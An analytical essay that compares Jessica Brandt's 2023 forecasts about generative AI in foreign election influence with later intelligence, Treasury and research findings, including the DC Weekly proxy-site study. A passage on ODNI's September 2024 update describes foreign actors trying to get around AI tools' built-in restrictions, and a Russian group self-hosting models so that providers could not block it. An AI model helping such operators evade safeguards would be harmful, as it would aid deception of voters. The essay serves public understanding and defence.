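# Jessica Brandt's warnings about AI in foreign influence operations, compared with the 2024 elections

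## What Jessica Brandt warned of in 2023

Jessica Brandt is an American researcher who studies how authoritarian governments interfere in democratic politics. In the autumn of 2023, she publicly described how Russia, China and others might use generative AI to influence the American elections of November 2024. At the time, she was policy director of the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to her Council on Foreign Relations biography, she was the first director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the office that coordinated US intelligence on such interference, from late 2023 to 2025.

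An influence operation is an organised, often hidden effort to shape what a population believes or does. Its messages may be true or false. Foreign malign influence is the narrower official term for subversive, undeclared, criminal or coercive influence activity by or for a foreign government. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is the kind that produces text. A deepfake is AI-made audio, imagery or video that falsely depicts a real person saying or doing something.

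People who say that AI "played a role" in an influence operation may mean that the operators used it, that it made their work cheaper, faster or harder to detect, or that it changed what voters believed or did. Evidence that operators used AI is fairly easy to find, but it is little help in judging whether AI improved their work and almost none in judging whether it affected voters. Brandt moves between all three meanings in her warnings.

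Brandt studied propaganda before she turned to AI. According to her June 2023 Brookings CV, she was head of policy and research at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project on authoritarian interference, from 2019 to 2021, and returned to Brookings in 2021. There she published studies of Russian and Chinese state media, several with her colleague Valerie Wirtschafter. They covered how Kremlin outlets performed on Google News, how Beijing exploited search results about Xinjiang and COVID-19, and how popular American podcasters spread Russian stories about Ukraine. In much of what she said about AI in 2023, Brandt took a technique from that earlier work and considered what would happen when text and audio cost almost nothing to produce.

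### An answer in May, a podcast and a Senate statement

When Brandt testified to a Senate subcommittee on 3 May 2023 about the "information wars" with Russia and China, AI was still a minor part of her argument. Her written text, *An information strategy for the United States* (2023), mentions it only as a way for American broadcasters to translate their work cheaply. The threat from AI came up near the end of the hearing, when Senator Pete Ricketts asked about deepfakes. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Brandt replied that generative AI "could have enormous effects" on the information environment, and that it might change who runs operations, how they behave, and how persuasive and discoverable their content is.

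Specialists already used that division into actors, behaviour and content. Goldstein and colleagues had organised their forecast around it a few months earlier in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). Their report was a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre, and Brandt later linked to it in her work.

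Brandt gave her fuller account in two places. The first is *AI's Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt*, an interview with James Lindsay on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast The President's Inbox. The podcast's feed dates the episode to 12 September 2023, just under fourteen months before the vote. The second is the written *Statement of Jessica Brandt* (2023), which she submitted on 8 November to the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened to prepare AI legislation. The statement is more careful than the loose, quick interview, and her doubts in it are more specific.

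Brandt told Lindsay that her predictions were all "conjecture". In the statement she called any forecast "inherently conjectural", because AI and influence operations were both changing fast, and judged that generative AI was "more likely to exacerbate existing threats than to create wholly new ones". Lindsay pressed her on this point, recalling that in 2020 ordinary photographs of supposedly mishandled ballots had fed stories of fraud without any help from AI. She agreed, and added the example of a video of Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. She thought deepfakes posed the same kind of problem "at a different order of magnitude".

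### Her four categories

**Deepfakes.** Brandt warned that cheap tools would, for the first time in a presidential campaign, let almost anyone copy a voice or make a realistic picture of a real person. A foreign government could use them to stage an "October surprise", a revelation just before the vote. She was less worried about fakes of the major candidates, which she said on the podcast would probably be debunked "very, very quickly", than about fakes of election officials. Her example was a supposedly leaked phone call in which an official seems to admit to malpractice, and which many accounts then spread from platform to platform and into the news. She also named prominent journalists as targets.

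Brandt was sceptical of one scenario that other commentators feared, in which robocalls (automated phone calls) would use a cloned voice to give voters false polling instructions. She wrote that it was "not clear why an actor would choose to use AI-generated content" for this when simpler audio, images or text, or real material taken out of context, would probably work just as well. She applied the same doubt to "numerous other cases". If her doubt holds for most fakes, a foreign government could spread false pictures throughout an election and AI would have added very little to the effect.

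Brandt thought robocalls that converse with voters might be new. They would answer a voter's worries on the spot, with replies designed to mislead or polarise. False claims in these calls would be harder for candidates to contest than those in advertisements, because only the voter would hear them.

**Large volumes of unique text.** Early bot campaigns pasted the same sentences across many accounts, and many detection systems look for that repetition. An LLM can avoid it by wording one point a thousand different ways. Brandt argued that the same ability could be used to flood members of Congress with letters from constituents who do not exist. Officials might then misjudge what voters want, or become unable to tell which letters deserve an answer. On the podcast, she extended this warning to public comments on rules proposed by US agencies.

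She also expected LLMs to write long articles for state media and for proxy sites, which pose as independent news outlets but publish a foreign government's propaganda. Russia had repeatedly given such sites a local voice by hiring freelance journalists in the countries it targeted, who did not know whom they were writing for. She thought AI-written articles could be even harder to identify.

Brandt was also concerned about search engines. Her research had found that Russian and Chinese state media came to dominate the results for certain terms by publishing a lot of fresh, relevant material. She thought LLMs might help defenders catch up, but that the problem was more likely to get worse because state media were probably better organised and more motivated. This is one of the few places where she compared the gains to defenders and attackers and judged which would be greater.

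**Personalised and tested messages.** A/B testing means publishing several versions of a message and keeping the one that gets the best response. If each version costs almost nothing, a propagandist can try many, which Brandt compared to throwing spaghetti at the wall to see what sticks. Personalisation instead fits the message to each recipient. Brandt treated the two together, and discussed testing under volume on the podcast but under persuasiveness in the statement. Each needs its own evidence, though. A test identifies the wording that does best across an audience, usually by counting clicks or shares, and a person can click on a headline without believing it.

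The most concrete danger in this category is phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into handing over passwords or access. A phishing message can succeed by fooling one member of a campaign's staff, without changing anyone's political views. Phishing was essential to the theft and leaking of documents in 2016, which Brandt considered arguably the most consequential part of Russia's operation that year. Chatbots and cloned voices could make such messages more convincing. She thought congressional campaigns were especially exposed, since they are often small start-ups with little to spend on security.

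**Doubt that the truth can be known.** On the podcast, Brandt called this danger "the most important one". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they may stop trusting genuine recordings, which lets the guilty dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. She pointed to the war in Gaza, where people were already disregarding real images because they suspected AI had made them. In her view, this harms democracies more than autocracies, because citizens who govern themselves need some shared way to settle what is true.

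The idea appeared in Brandt's earlier work. *Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape* (Brandt and Frankland, 2020) described "perception hacking", in which an operator uses the expectation of manipulation to claim that manipulation has happened. On the day of the 2018 midterms, for instance, a website claiming to belong to Russia's best-known troll farm announced that it had run a successful secret campaign, and posted purported results of every Senate race before the polls had closed. Officials face an awkward choice about exposing such operations, because loud warnings spread the suspicion that the operator wants to create. Labels carry a similar risk. Brandt told Lindsay that platforms are "inadvertently blessing" whatever has no label if they mark some AI content and miss the rest.

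Brandt words this warning more firmly than her others. In the list that opens her statement, she says that deepfakes and personalised messages "could" happen, but that scepticism about objective truth "is likely to increase". This scepticism is also the only category that requires neither a successful deepfake nor a foreign operation, which makes it plausible but hard to attribute to any government.

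### Russia and China

Brandt expected Russia and China to use the technology differently. She had explained her reasoning in June, in testimony to a House subcommittee about Latin America (Brandt 2023). Russia is by many measures a declining power that gains from disorder among its rivals. It has little to lose from exposure, so it cares little about attribution (establishing who is behind an operation). China is a rising power that wants a new order more favourable to itself, and it has a lot to lose from getting caught.

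She applied this to AI on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. Russia, she said, might spam the inboxes of elected representatives just to make government work worse. China would be more likely to invent many internet users who agree with Beijing about Xinjiang. She said China had considered interfering in the 2020 American election and decided against it. "That's just not their game," she said. Lindsay objected that Beijing had interfered in Canada and Australia. She accepted that, and said China's method was subtler and relied on inducements and winning over political leaders.

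Brandt thought China's weakness was that it understood distant societies poorly, whereas Russia was very good at finding and widening a country's divisions. Software that gauges public sentiment, combined with mass testing of messages, might let China learn by trial and error what it could not judge in advance, and so "they might get better". Lower costs alone would matter less, because China could already pay for what it wanted. If she was right, AI would help China more than Russia, which already had the skill. She hardly mentioned Iran, which Lindsay had listed as hostile, and the November statement does not mention it at all.

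### A stronger warning and a cooler one

Brandt's warning was moderate by the standards of 2023. That February, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing* in The Hill. They feared most for people living under autocracies, who receive far more of their governments' propaganda than foreigners do. But they also wrote that generative AI, combined with advances in targeted advertising and other precise propaganda techniques, "portends a revolution in the speed, scale and credibility" of influence operations abroad, and that ChatGPT had already shown it could automate Chinese and Russian disinformation at the push of a button. Unlike Brandt, they did not consider whether cheaper fakes might serve a propagandist just as well.

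Wirtschafter, Brandt's frequent co-author, listed similar dangers in Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* early in 2024, but she was less alarmed. She added figures on how often AI came up in fact-checking. Users of the social network X can attach corrective notes to misleading posts. Of more than 300,000 notes written over a year, a little over 1 percent mentioned AI-related terms. Of roughly 1,300 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false since the launch of ChatGPT, 6 percent did. She concluded that the effect of generative AI had "not matched" the early expectations.

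These measures are rough, and Wirtschafter thought they were probably undercounts because each source covers only part of what circulates. They also depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved, which is least likely with the fluent, varied text that worried Brandt. Still, they are evidence against a flood of obvious fakes. Most misleading pictures and videos were still old or miscaptioned ones, much as Brandt's remark about simpler methods would suggest.

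Two of Wirtschafter's cases test Brandt's expectations more closely. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip spread in which the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers quickly found signs of fabrication, as Brandt would have predicted. But a 48-hour ban on election coverage limited the correction's spread, so debunking the clip quickly was not enough to counter it. In Argentina that autumn, recordings appeared of a would-be economy minister apparently offering government posts for sexual favours. His party's presidential candidate dismissed them as fabrications, possibly made with AI. Nobody had established whether the recordings were real, and that doubt was enough to let the party deny them.

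### Turning "could" into something checkable

In most of her claims, Brandt says that something could happen but gives no probability. Forecasters commonly grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not occur, someone who gave it a 70 percent chance scores 0.49, and someone who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01. "Could" is compatible with either probability, so a claim that uses it cannot be scored this way. No outcome can refute such a warning, and even if the event occurs, that shows only that Brandt had thought of it.

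Goldstein and colleagues had the same difficulty. They called most of their scenarios "possibilities rather than inevitabilities", but they made one "high confidence judgment", that language models would be useful for influence operations. That is a modest claim, but an observer can check it. Brandt was advising senators on what to prepare for, and it can be sensible to prepare for something improbable. An observer can check the mechanism she proposed, the direction in which she expected things to move, and her hedges, which are also predictions.

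| Brandt's claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign deepfakes will target election officials and journalists as well as candidates | Fakes of such people that investigators trace to a foreign government | Foreign fakes only of famous politicians, or none |
| Fakes of major candidates will fail quickly | Corrections within hours that reach most of the audience | A fake that circulates for days, or outruns its correction |
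| Simpler fakes will often work as well as AI | Operators keep using staged or miscaptioned material and reach as many people with it | AI fakes win clearly more reach or belief |
| LLMs will feed proxy sites and make campaigns harder to find | AI text on such sites, higher output, slower detection | Investigators find AI-assisted campaigns as easily as before |
| Invented letters will mislead officials | A flood of AI-written letters traced to a foreign government | Searches of official inboxes that find none |
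| Testing and personalisation will make messages more persuasive | Experiments in which tailored messages shift opinion more than generic ones | Tailored and generic messages perform alike |
| AI will improve phishing against campaigns | Break-ins that began with an AI-made lure | Break-ins that rely on the old methods |
| Doubt about genuine material will grow | People reject true images more often than before; politicians profit by crying "fake" | Trust in genuine material holds steady |
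| Russia will disrupt; China will mostly leave US elections alone but may get better at persuasion | Russian operations that stir division; Chinese ones that avoid the contest but draw growing audiences | A Chinese campaign for or against a presidential candidate, or no gain in Chinese reach |

The claim about detection is the hardest of these to test, because nobody can count campaigns that go undetected. A low tally of AI-assisted operations could mean that few existed or that the good ones stayed hidden. The claims about persuasion and doubt are about what voters think, so a list of exposed operations cannot settle them.

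## What US intelligence agencies reported during the 2024 campaign

Brandt took over the government's Foreign Malign Influence Center in late 2023, less than two months after she sent the Senate her forecast. An acting director had led the center until then, according to The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race* (2024). She had a staff of about a dozen. Her deputy, a career official, was also the election threats executive, the Director of National Intelligence's main adviser on election security.

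### The center and its rules for disclosure

The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Congress created the center in December 2019, after the agencies had concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2016 election, and it opened in September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). Its staff combined the agencies' intelligence on influence campaigns by Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and others, and warned policymakers and Congress about them.

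The center also ran the process for deciding whether to tell anyone outside government about a foreign operation. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* sets out the steps. When intelligence about an operation comes in, ODNI convenes a panel of experts from several agencies, the Credibility Assessment Group, to judge how credible it is. Their assessment may then go to more senior officials from the same agencies and from the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, who consider whether to notify anyone. If they recommend a private notice, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security tells the people or organisations concerned. If they recommend a public one, the Director of National Intelligence calls together cabinet secretaries and agency heads, mostly political appointees, who decide whether to go public, what to disclose and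 which agency should do it.

Officials must weigh how specific the information is, whether disclosure would expose secret sources and methods, and whether disclosure would make the operation less effective. They may not consider partisan politics or issue a notice intended to censor or chill political speech. CyberScoop reported that an earlier version of the rules also required officials to consider whether disclosure would "re-amplify the adversary's message". Brandt had described the same dilemma in her work on perception hacking.

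Under these rules, officials may keep an operation secret because the evidence is vague, the source is too valuable to expose, or publicity would help the operator. The public notices of 2024 therefore cover only some of the operations agencies knew about, and nobody outside government knows how representative those are.

### AI in the updates from July to October

ODNI briefed reporters and published short updates as the election approached. The Washington Times (2024) reported that at a briefing on 9 July, an unnamed official called AI "a malign influence accelerant" and said it let operators tailor fake audio and video more quickly and convincingly. The examples came from abroad. In Taiwan, dozens of videos had shown AI-generated newsreaders reading from a book of supposed scandals about the former president, and US agencies thought China was probably responsible. In India, millions of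 people had clicked on AI-generated advertisements depicting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other politicians. For the American election, officials were still only watching for foreign deepfakes and large volumes of false information.

Officials also described Chinese efforts to learn about American audiences. Brandt had thought AI might help Beijing overcome its weak understanding of them. In July, the official told reporters that China wanted to collect more data from American social media, "probably to better understand and eventually manipulate public opinion". ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) added that Chinese government bodies had worked with a technology company to produce content more efficiently and make it connect with local audiences. Neither account identifies AI as the means, so they support her view of China's aims more than her view of how China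 would pursue them.

ODNI did not mention AI in its late-July update. Its main concerns were the marketing and public relations firms that foreign governments hired to hide their involvement, and the Americans, some of them unwitting, who spread Russia's messages. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) mentioned AI in a single clause, which noted that Iran was using it to help publish fake news articles. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) covered congressional races and did not mention AI. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), officials expected a surge of foreign social media posts, "some of which are likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced".

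There was also a secret memorandum about the period after the vote, dated 8 October and released by ODNI with redactions two weeks later. Roll Call's *US details how foreign powers could try to sow discord after voting* (2024) reported that the memorandum, a forecast much like Brandt's own, warned that foreign actors could use generative AI to post fake election results or videos.

### The September verdict

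ODNI made AI its main subject only once, in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). Officials presented the update to reporters on 23 September, and one of them said, "Our update today makes clear that this is now happening here," according to Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024).

ODNI reported that Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Some of it imitated or was about prominent Americans. The content was part of Russia's wider effort to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris and the Democrats, and it played on divisive subjects such as immigration. ODNI added that Russia had released and spread this material to varying degrees. The amount Russia made therefore does not show how many Americans saw it.

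Iran used AI to write social media posts and articles for websites that posed as real news outlets. The posts and articles were in English and Spanish, targeted voters across the political spectrum, and covered subjects such as the war in Gaza and the presidential candidates. Brandt had predicted AI-written articles on proxy sites, but from Russia.

China used AI in broader operations to improve its image around the world and to inflame American arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. Its tools included AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures. ODNI had seen no Chinese use of AI in operations aimed at the outcome of US elections. Brandt had expected China mostly to leave American elections alone. The agencies found that it did so in the 2024 presidential race, but she underestimated its efforts in congressional races. In October, the agencies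 reported that China was trying to influence those races, whatever the candidate's party, where it saw a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan.

An unnamed ODNI official summed up the agencies' view at the briefing: AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". The first half of that phrase dates from July, before the agencies had published any American examples. According to the September update, the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could overcome three obstacles:

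- They had to get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being caught.
- They had to develop sophisticated models of their own.
- They had to aim the content at the right people and get it in front of them.

"Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas," a senior official told reporters, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses* (2024). The official's reason was that the quality was "not as believable as you might expect" and that various tools could often identify the material. But officials could judge only the fakes they had found, which would exclude any good enough to escape detection.

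Later evidence qualifies the verdict. On 31 December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that worked with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the group used generative AI to write disinformation quickly for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. The same story appeared on several sites, so they seemed to confirm one another. The group built its own server to host the AI tools so that foreign web-hosting companies could not block its work. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent of the apartment that housed it.

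This group had at least partly overcome the first obstacle, because a company cannot suspend an account on a server it does not control. It is less clear whether the group had overcome the second, since an operator can run a model that someone else developed and released. The Treasury gave no figures for how many Americans read the sites, which leaves the third obstacle unresolved. The case is good evidence that AI made a Russian operation faster and harder to shut down, but not that AI made it persuasive.

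The agencies did not try to measure whether the foreign efforts persuaded voters. At the September briefing, officials declined to describe the efforts' scope or impact, partly because that analysis would have required monitoring social media activity that the First Amendment protects. When the agencies called AI an "accelerant," they were therefore judging how operators worked, not how the work affected voters.

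The verdict also closely resembles Brandt's statement of November 2023, in which she judged that AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones. This is not independent confirmation, because Brandt now led the office that coordinated intelligence on the subject, and her expectations may have shaped how it framed its findings. The secret intelligence she had access to may also have changed her views. The officials who spoke to reporters were anonymous, so the published accounts don't show whether any of the words were hers. However, the updates gave the view of the whole intelligence community, and the findings about who used which tools are much more specific than anything she had predicted.

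### The hit-and-run that never happened

One of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign was a video, made without AI, in which a woman claimed that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven away. There is no evidence that this happened. The video spread through the website of a made-up San Francisco television station. Microsoft traced the video to Russia and reported that the makers had used paid actors. ODNI also attributed the video to Russia in its mid-September update, and its officials told reporters that it was staged without AI.

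The hit-and-run video is a good test of Brandt's remark that simpler fakes would often work just as well, because Russia was already making AI content in every medium and still chose to hire actors. A staged video shows a real person, so software for detecting synthetic faces and voices doesn't flag it. The accuser was also a stranger, so viewers had no genuine recordings of her to compare with the fake. Brandt had expected deepfakes of major candidates to fail quickly, and the makers of this video avoided that problem by having someone else talk about the candidate.

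The case confirms only part of what Brandt suggested. A well-resourced operator still found staging worthwhile, but the agencies published no comparison with a similar AI fake that would show whether staging worked "just as well". Such a comparison would have to cover the audience each fake reached and what that audience believed. The line between the two methods is also not always clear. Russia spread altered videos of Harris's speeches, and officials said the makers might have used either ordinary editing tools or AI.

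### Fake ballots, fake fraud and stolen documents

Late in the campaign, Russian operators turned to false claims about the voting itself. One widely shared video purported to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a commentary on the center's later fate, credits the center with helping politicians of both parties debunk the video quickly. The commentary also calls the video a "deepfake", which is the commentators' label and not an official finding.

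On 4 November, the day before the vote, ODNI (2024) issued a joint statement with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect election systems. The three agencies said Russian actors had "manufactured" a video interview with a person who claimed to know of fraud in Arizona, involving fake overseas ballots and changes to the voter rolls in Harris's favour. They said Russian actors had also posted an article accusing officials across the swing states of plotting fraud such as ballot stuffing. The agencies did not mention AI, and "manufactured" could equally describe a video made with a script and an actor.

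The evidence is similar for a smear against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. In late October, ODNI reported that Russian actors had made content accusing him of crimes earlier in his career, and that analysts had found "several indicators of manipulation" in the files. The Treasury later wrote that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. It listed this in addition to the group's use of generative AI. The Treasury also accused the group of producing deepfakes about candidates, but did not say the video was one of them.

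In these public statements, officials did not attribute any of the late videos to AI. Brandt was right that foreign operators would target election officials. But she specifically feared a cloned voice in a supposedly leaked phone call, while in the case the agencies described in November, the operators accused the officials in an article.

Iran's most serious operation was also a kind Brandt had worried about. Iranian hackers broke into Trump campaign accounts and stole documents. On 18 September, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA jointly reported that in late June and early July the hackers had emailed an excerpt to people then associated with Joe Biden's campaign. The agencies had no information that any of the recipients replied. The hackers also kept sending stolen material to American news organisations.

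Brandt was right to worry about phishing-style tricks. The Treasury reported that Iran had used "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up access, to reach people close to both presidential campaigns. Officials did not mention AI in connection with the break-in, and ODNI's early-September update listed Iran's hacking and leaking separately from its use of AI to publish fake articles. Iran may have used a chatbot to write its lures without anyone noticing or announcing it, but the public evidence suggests that the break-in succeeded through an old method.

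### A missing assessment

After the 2022 midterms, the intelligence agencies finished a classified assessment of foreign interference within 45 days, as an executive order required, and ODNI (2023) published a declassified version in December 2023. ODNI's *FMI Primer* (2024), a guide to foreign malign influence, explains that a law also requires the Director of National Intelligence to make such assessments public as far as protecting sources and methods allows.

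ODNI appears to have published no equivalent for 2024. The October memorandum is not a substitute, because it predates election day and ODNI blacked out large parts of it. The Treasury's sanctions announcement covers only two organisations. The public therefore has the agencies' statements from during the campaign but no full assessment of it, and cannot check whether the agencies still thought in 2025 that AI had been no more than an accelerant.

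### The reduction of the center and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would shrink ODNI and move the center's main functions to other parts of it. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that ODNI's staff would be cut from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* called the center redundant because other units already monitored foreign influence, and estimated the savings at $7 million or more a year. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping the previous administration justify censorship.

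Whether the center is redundant depends on how one sees its job. Emerson Brooking, who studies foreign disinformation at the Atlantic Council think tank, said that it "was supposed to solve for redundancy" by sorting through many agencies' assessments and notifying those who needed to know. In Gulf News' *US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard slashes workforce, cuts budget by $700m*, he described Gabbard as ending the center "in all but name". By law, she cannot formally close it before the end of 2028.

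ODNI's main example of censorship is the government's contact with Twitter and other companies in October 2020, before Twitter removed a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. That was almost two years before the center opened and three years before Brandt arrived. The center did talk to technology companies in 2024. An official said at the September briefing that they discussed foreign adversaries' tools and tactics, and ways to authenticate material and trace its origin. The published updates describe foreign operations and contain no requests to remove content, but they do not show what officials said in private.

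For the November 2026 midterms, Gabbard appointed Dave Mastro of the National Intelligence Council and James Cangialosi of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to share the role of election threats executive. They told congressional staff that ODNI would keep the existing rules for notifying the public, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* (2026). But CISA was less able to pass warnings on, because it had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, and had cut back its training and digital security help for state and local election officials. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how a warning would now reach those officials.

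Gabbard had left by autumn, and Jay Clayton was in charge. In October, the agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of the threats to the midterms. Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, made some of its contents public by describing them to reporters (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The same month, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with the states and industry was weakening just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Two days before the vote, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted CNN's finding, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their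 weakest since 2016.

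## What case counts, company reports and a Russian news site show

The intelligence agencies published their conclusions about foreign AI use but kept most of the evidence secret. Journalists and academics published lists and data that anyone can check, though these include only what they noticed.

### A count of 78 cases

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 instances of AI use in 2024 elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The magazine WIRED had collected the cases. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and others involved chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. In another, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them out. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams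 that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 cases of political deception.

For each deceptive case, they estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because making a fake was already easy and the hard part is finding people who want to believe it. Other counts support this conclusion. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the 2024 American election, found "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI content.

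This supports Brandt's remark that simpler methods would often work as well, and it rests on many more cases than the staged hit-and-run video. But the estimate is a price per item, and a few hundred dollars is very little for one video that millions may see but a lot for each of a thousand differently worded posts. The estimate is therefore much more relevant to deepfakes than to the mass-produced text that also worried her.

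The list has the same bias as Wirtschafter's fact-checking figures because it depends on somebody noticing the AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found the small total surprising and accepted that many entries might be missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133. WIRED had also wrongly listed one video as AI-made when it showed a hired actor. The list is a fair guide to visible AI in elections but a poor guide to foreign influence operations, partly because at least 43 of the 78 cases were harmless uses or scams rather than covert attempts by a foreign government to sway voters.

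### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. Commentators had feared almost exactly this kind of deception, but the man behind the calls was an American political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

Brandt had doubted that anyone would bother to use AI for such a call. Somebody did, but her reasoning still holds, because the call played a fixed recording that, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a human impersonator could have made about as easily. It also lacked the one feature she thought might be new, the ability to respond to voters. According to the Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't*, the call did not appear to affect the vote much.

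### DC Weekly before and after AI

The best evidence on hidden text comes from a single Russian proxy site. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. The site's purpose was to launch about a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. The rest of the site was probably there mainly to make it look like a newspaper.

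Until September 2023, the operators copied articles onto the site word for word, largely from the Russian state outlet RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. They carelessly left the model's notes in some published articles, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats and Biden in a negative light. Other leftover notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators were probably also using AI to help choose stories.

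The researchers used these mistakes to work out when the site had switched to AI, then compared 22,889 articles published before and after the switch, between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of this comparison because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

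They also measured the range of topics. A statistical model estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. From those shares, they calculated the article's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article wholly about one topic scores 0, and an article spread across many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about 55 percent. This is weaker evidence of a broader site than it seems, because the researchers averaged the scores of individual articles. A newspaper that covered everything, one topic per article, would score close to 0. A second analysis shows more directly that the subject matter changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of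 the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults in an online survey. They analysed 880 responses. People who read an article were more likely to agree with its main claim than people who had not, whichever period it came from. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

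The operators therefore published far more, with no clear change in how persuasive the articles were. The older articles were other outlets' work, so the AI's articles were about as persuasive as professional partisan writing, at least to people the researchers had asked to read them. The survey can't show how many Americans would have read the site by choice. The researchers acknowledge that the before-and-after comparison can't rule out some other change in September, such as more staff or money.

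Volume alone was also less impressive than it might appear, since copying articles costs almost nothing. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's troll farm needed 400 people in 2016 to produce almost 1,000 items a week. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, part of that time without AI. AI added original wording and let the operators choose the slant.

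The switch came eight days after the date the podcast feed gives for Brandt's interview and seven weeks before her Senate statement. A Russian site aimed at Americans was already publishing LLM-written articles when she told senators that LLMs might write articles for proxy sites.

### Whether AI makes campaigns harder to find

Brandt expected varied wording to defeat detection systems that look for repetition, and on DC Weekly it did. Before the switch, the researchers could trace every story to an original with the same wording. Afterwards, searching for a sentence found nothing, but they could still match many articles to their sources because each pair shared facts, quotations, pictures and a publication date. The leftover notes removed any doubt, though a more careful operator would have deleted them.

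Analysts at the security company Recorded Future studied Election Watch, an English-language site run by a Russian operation called Doppelganger. AI-detection tools gave its articles high scores, but the analysts could not confirm that AI had written them, according to CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*. They had found the campaign without that confirmation. Its social media posts got a handful of views each, and one analyst called the reach of the AI content "negligible".

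Ordinary voters have a harder time spotting AI content than investigators do. The Brennan Center for Justice published tests of the major chatbots in August 2026, and Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that they were "uniformly bad" at recognising AI images. Some chatbots mistook images they had made themselves for real photographs. So AI has made individual items harder to recognise, but investigators have still found campaigns through the accounts, websites and habits of the people running them.

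### What the companies can see

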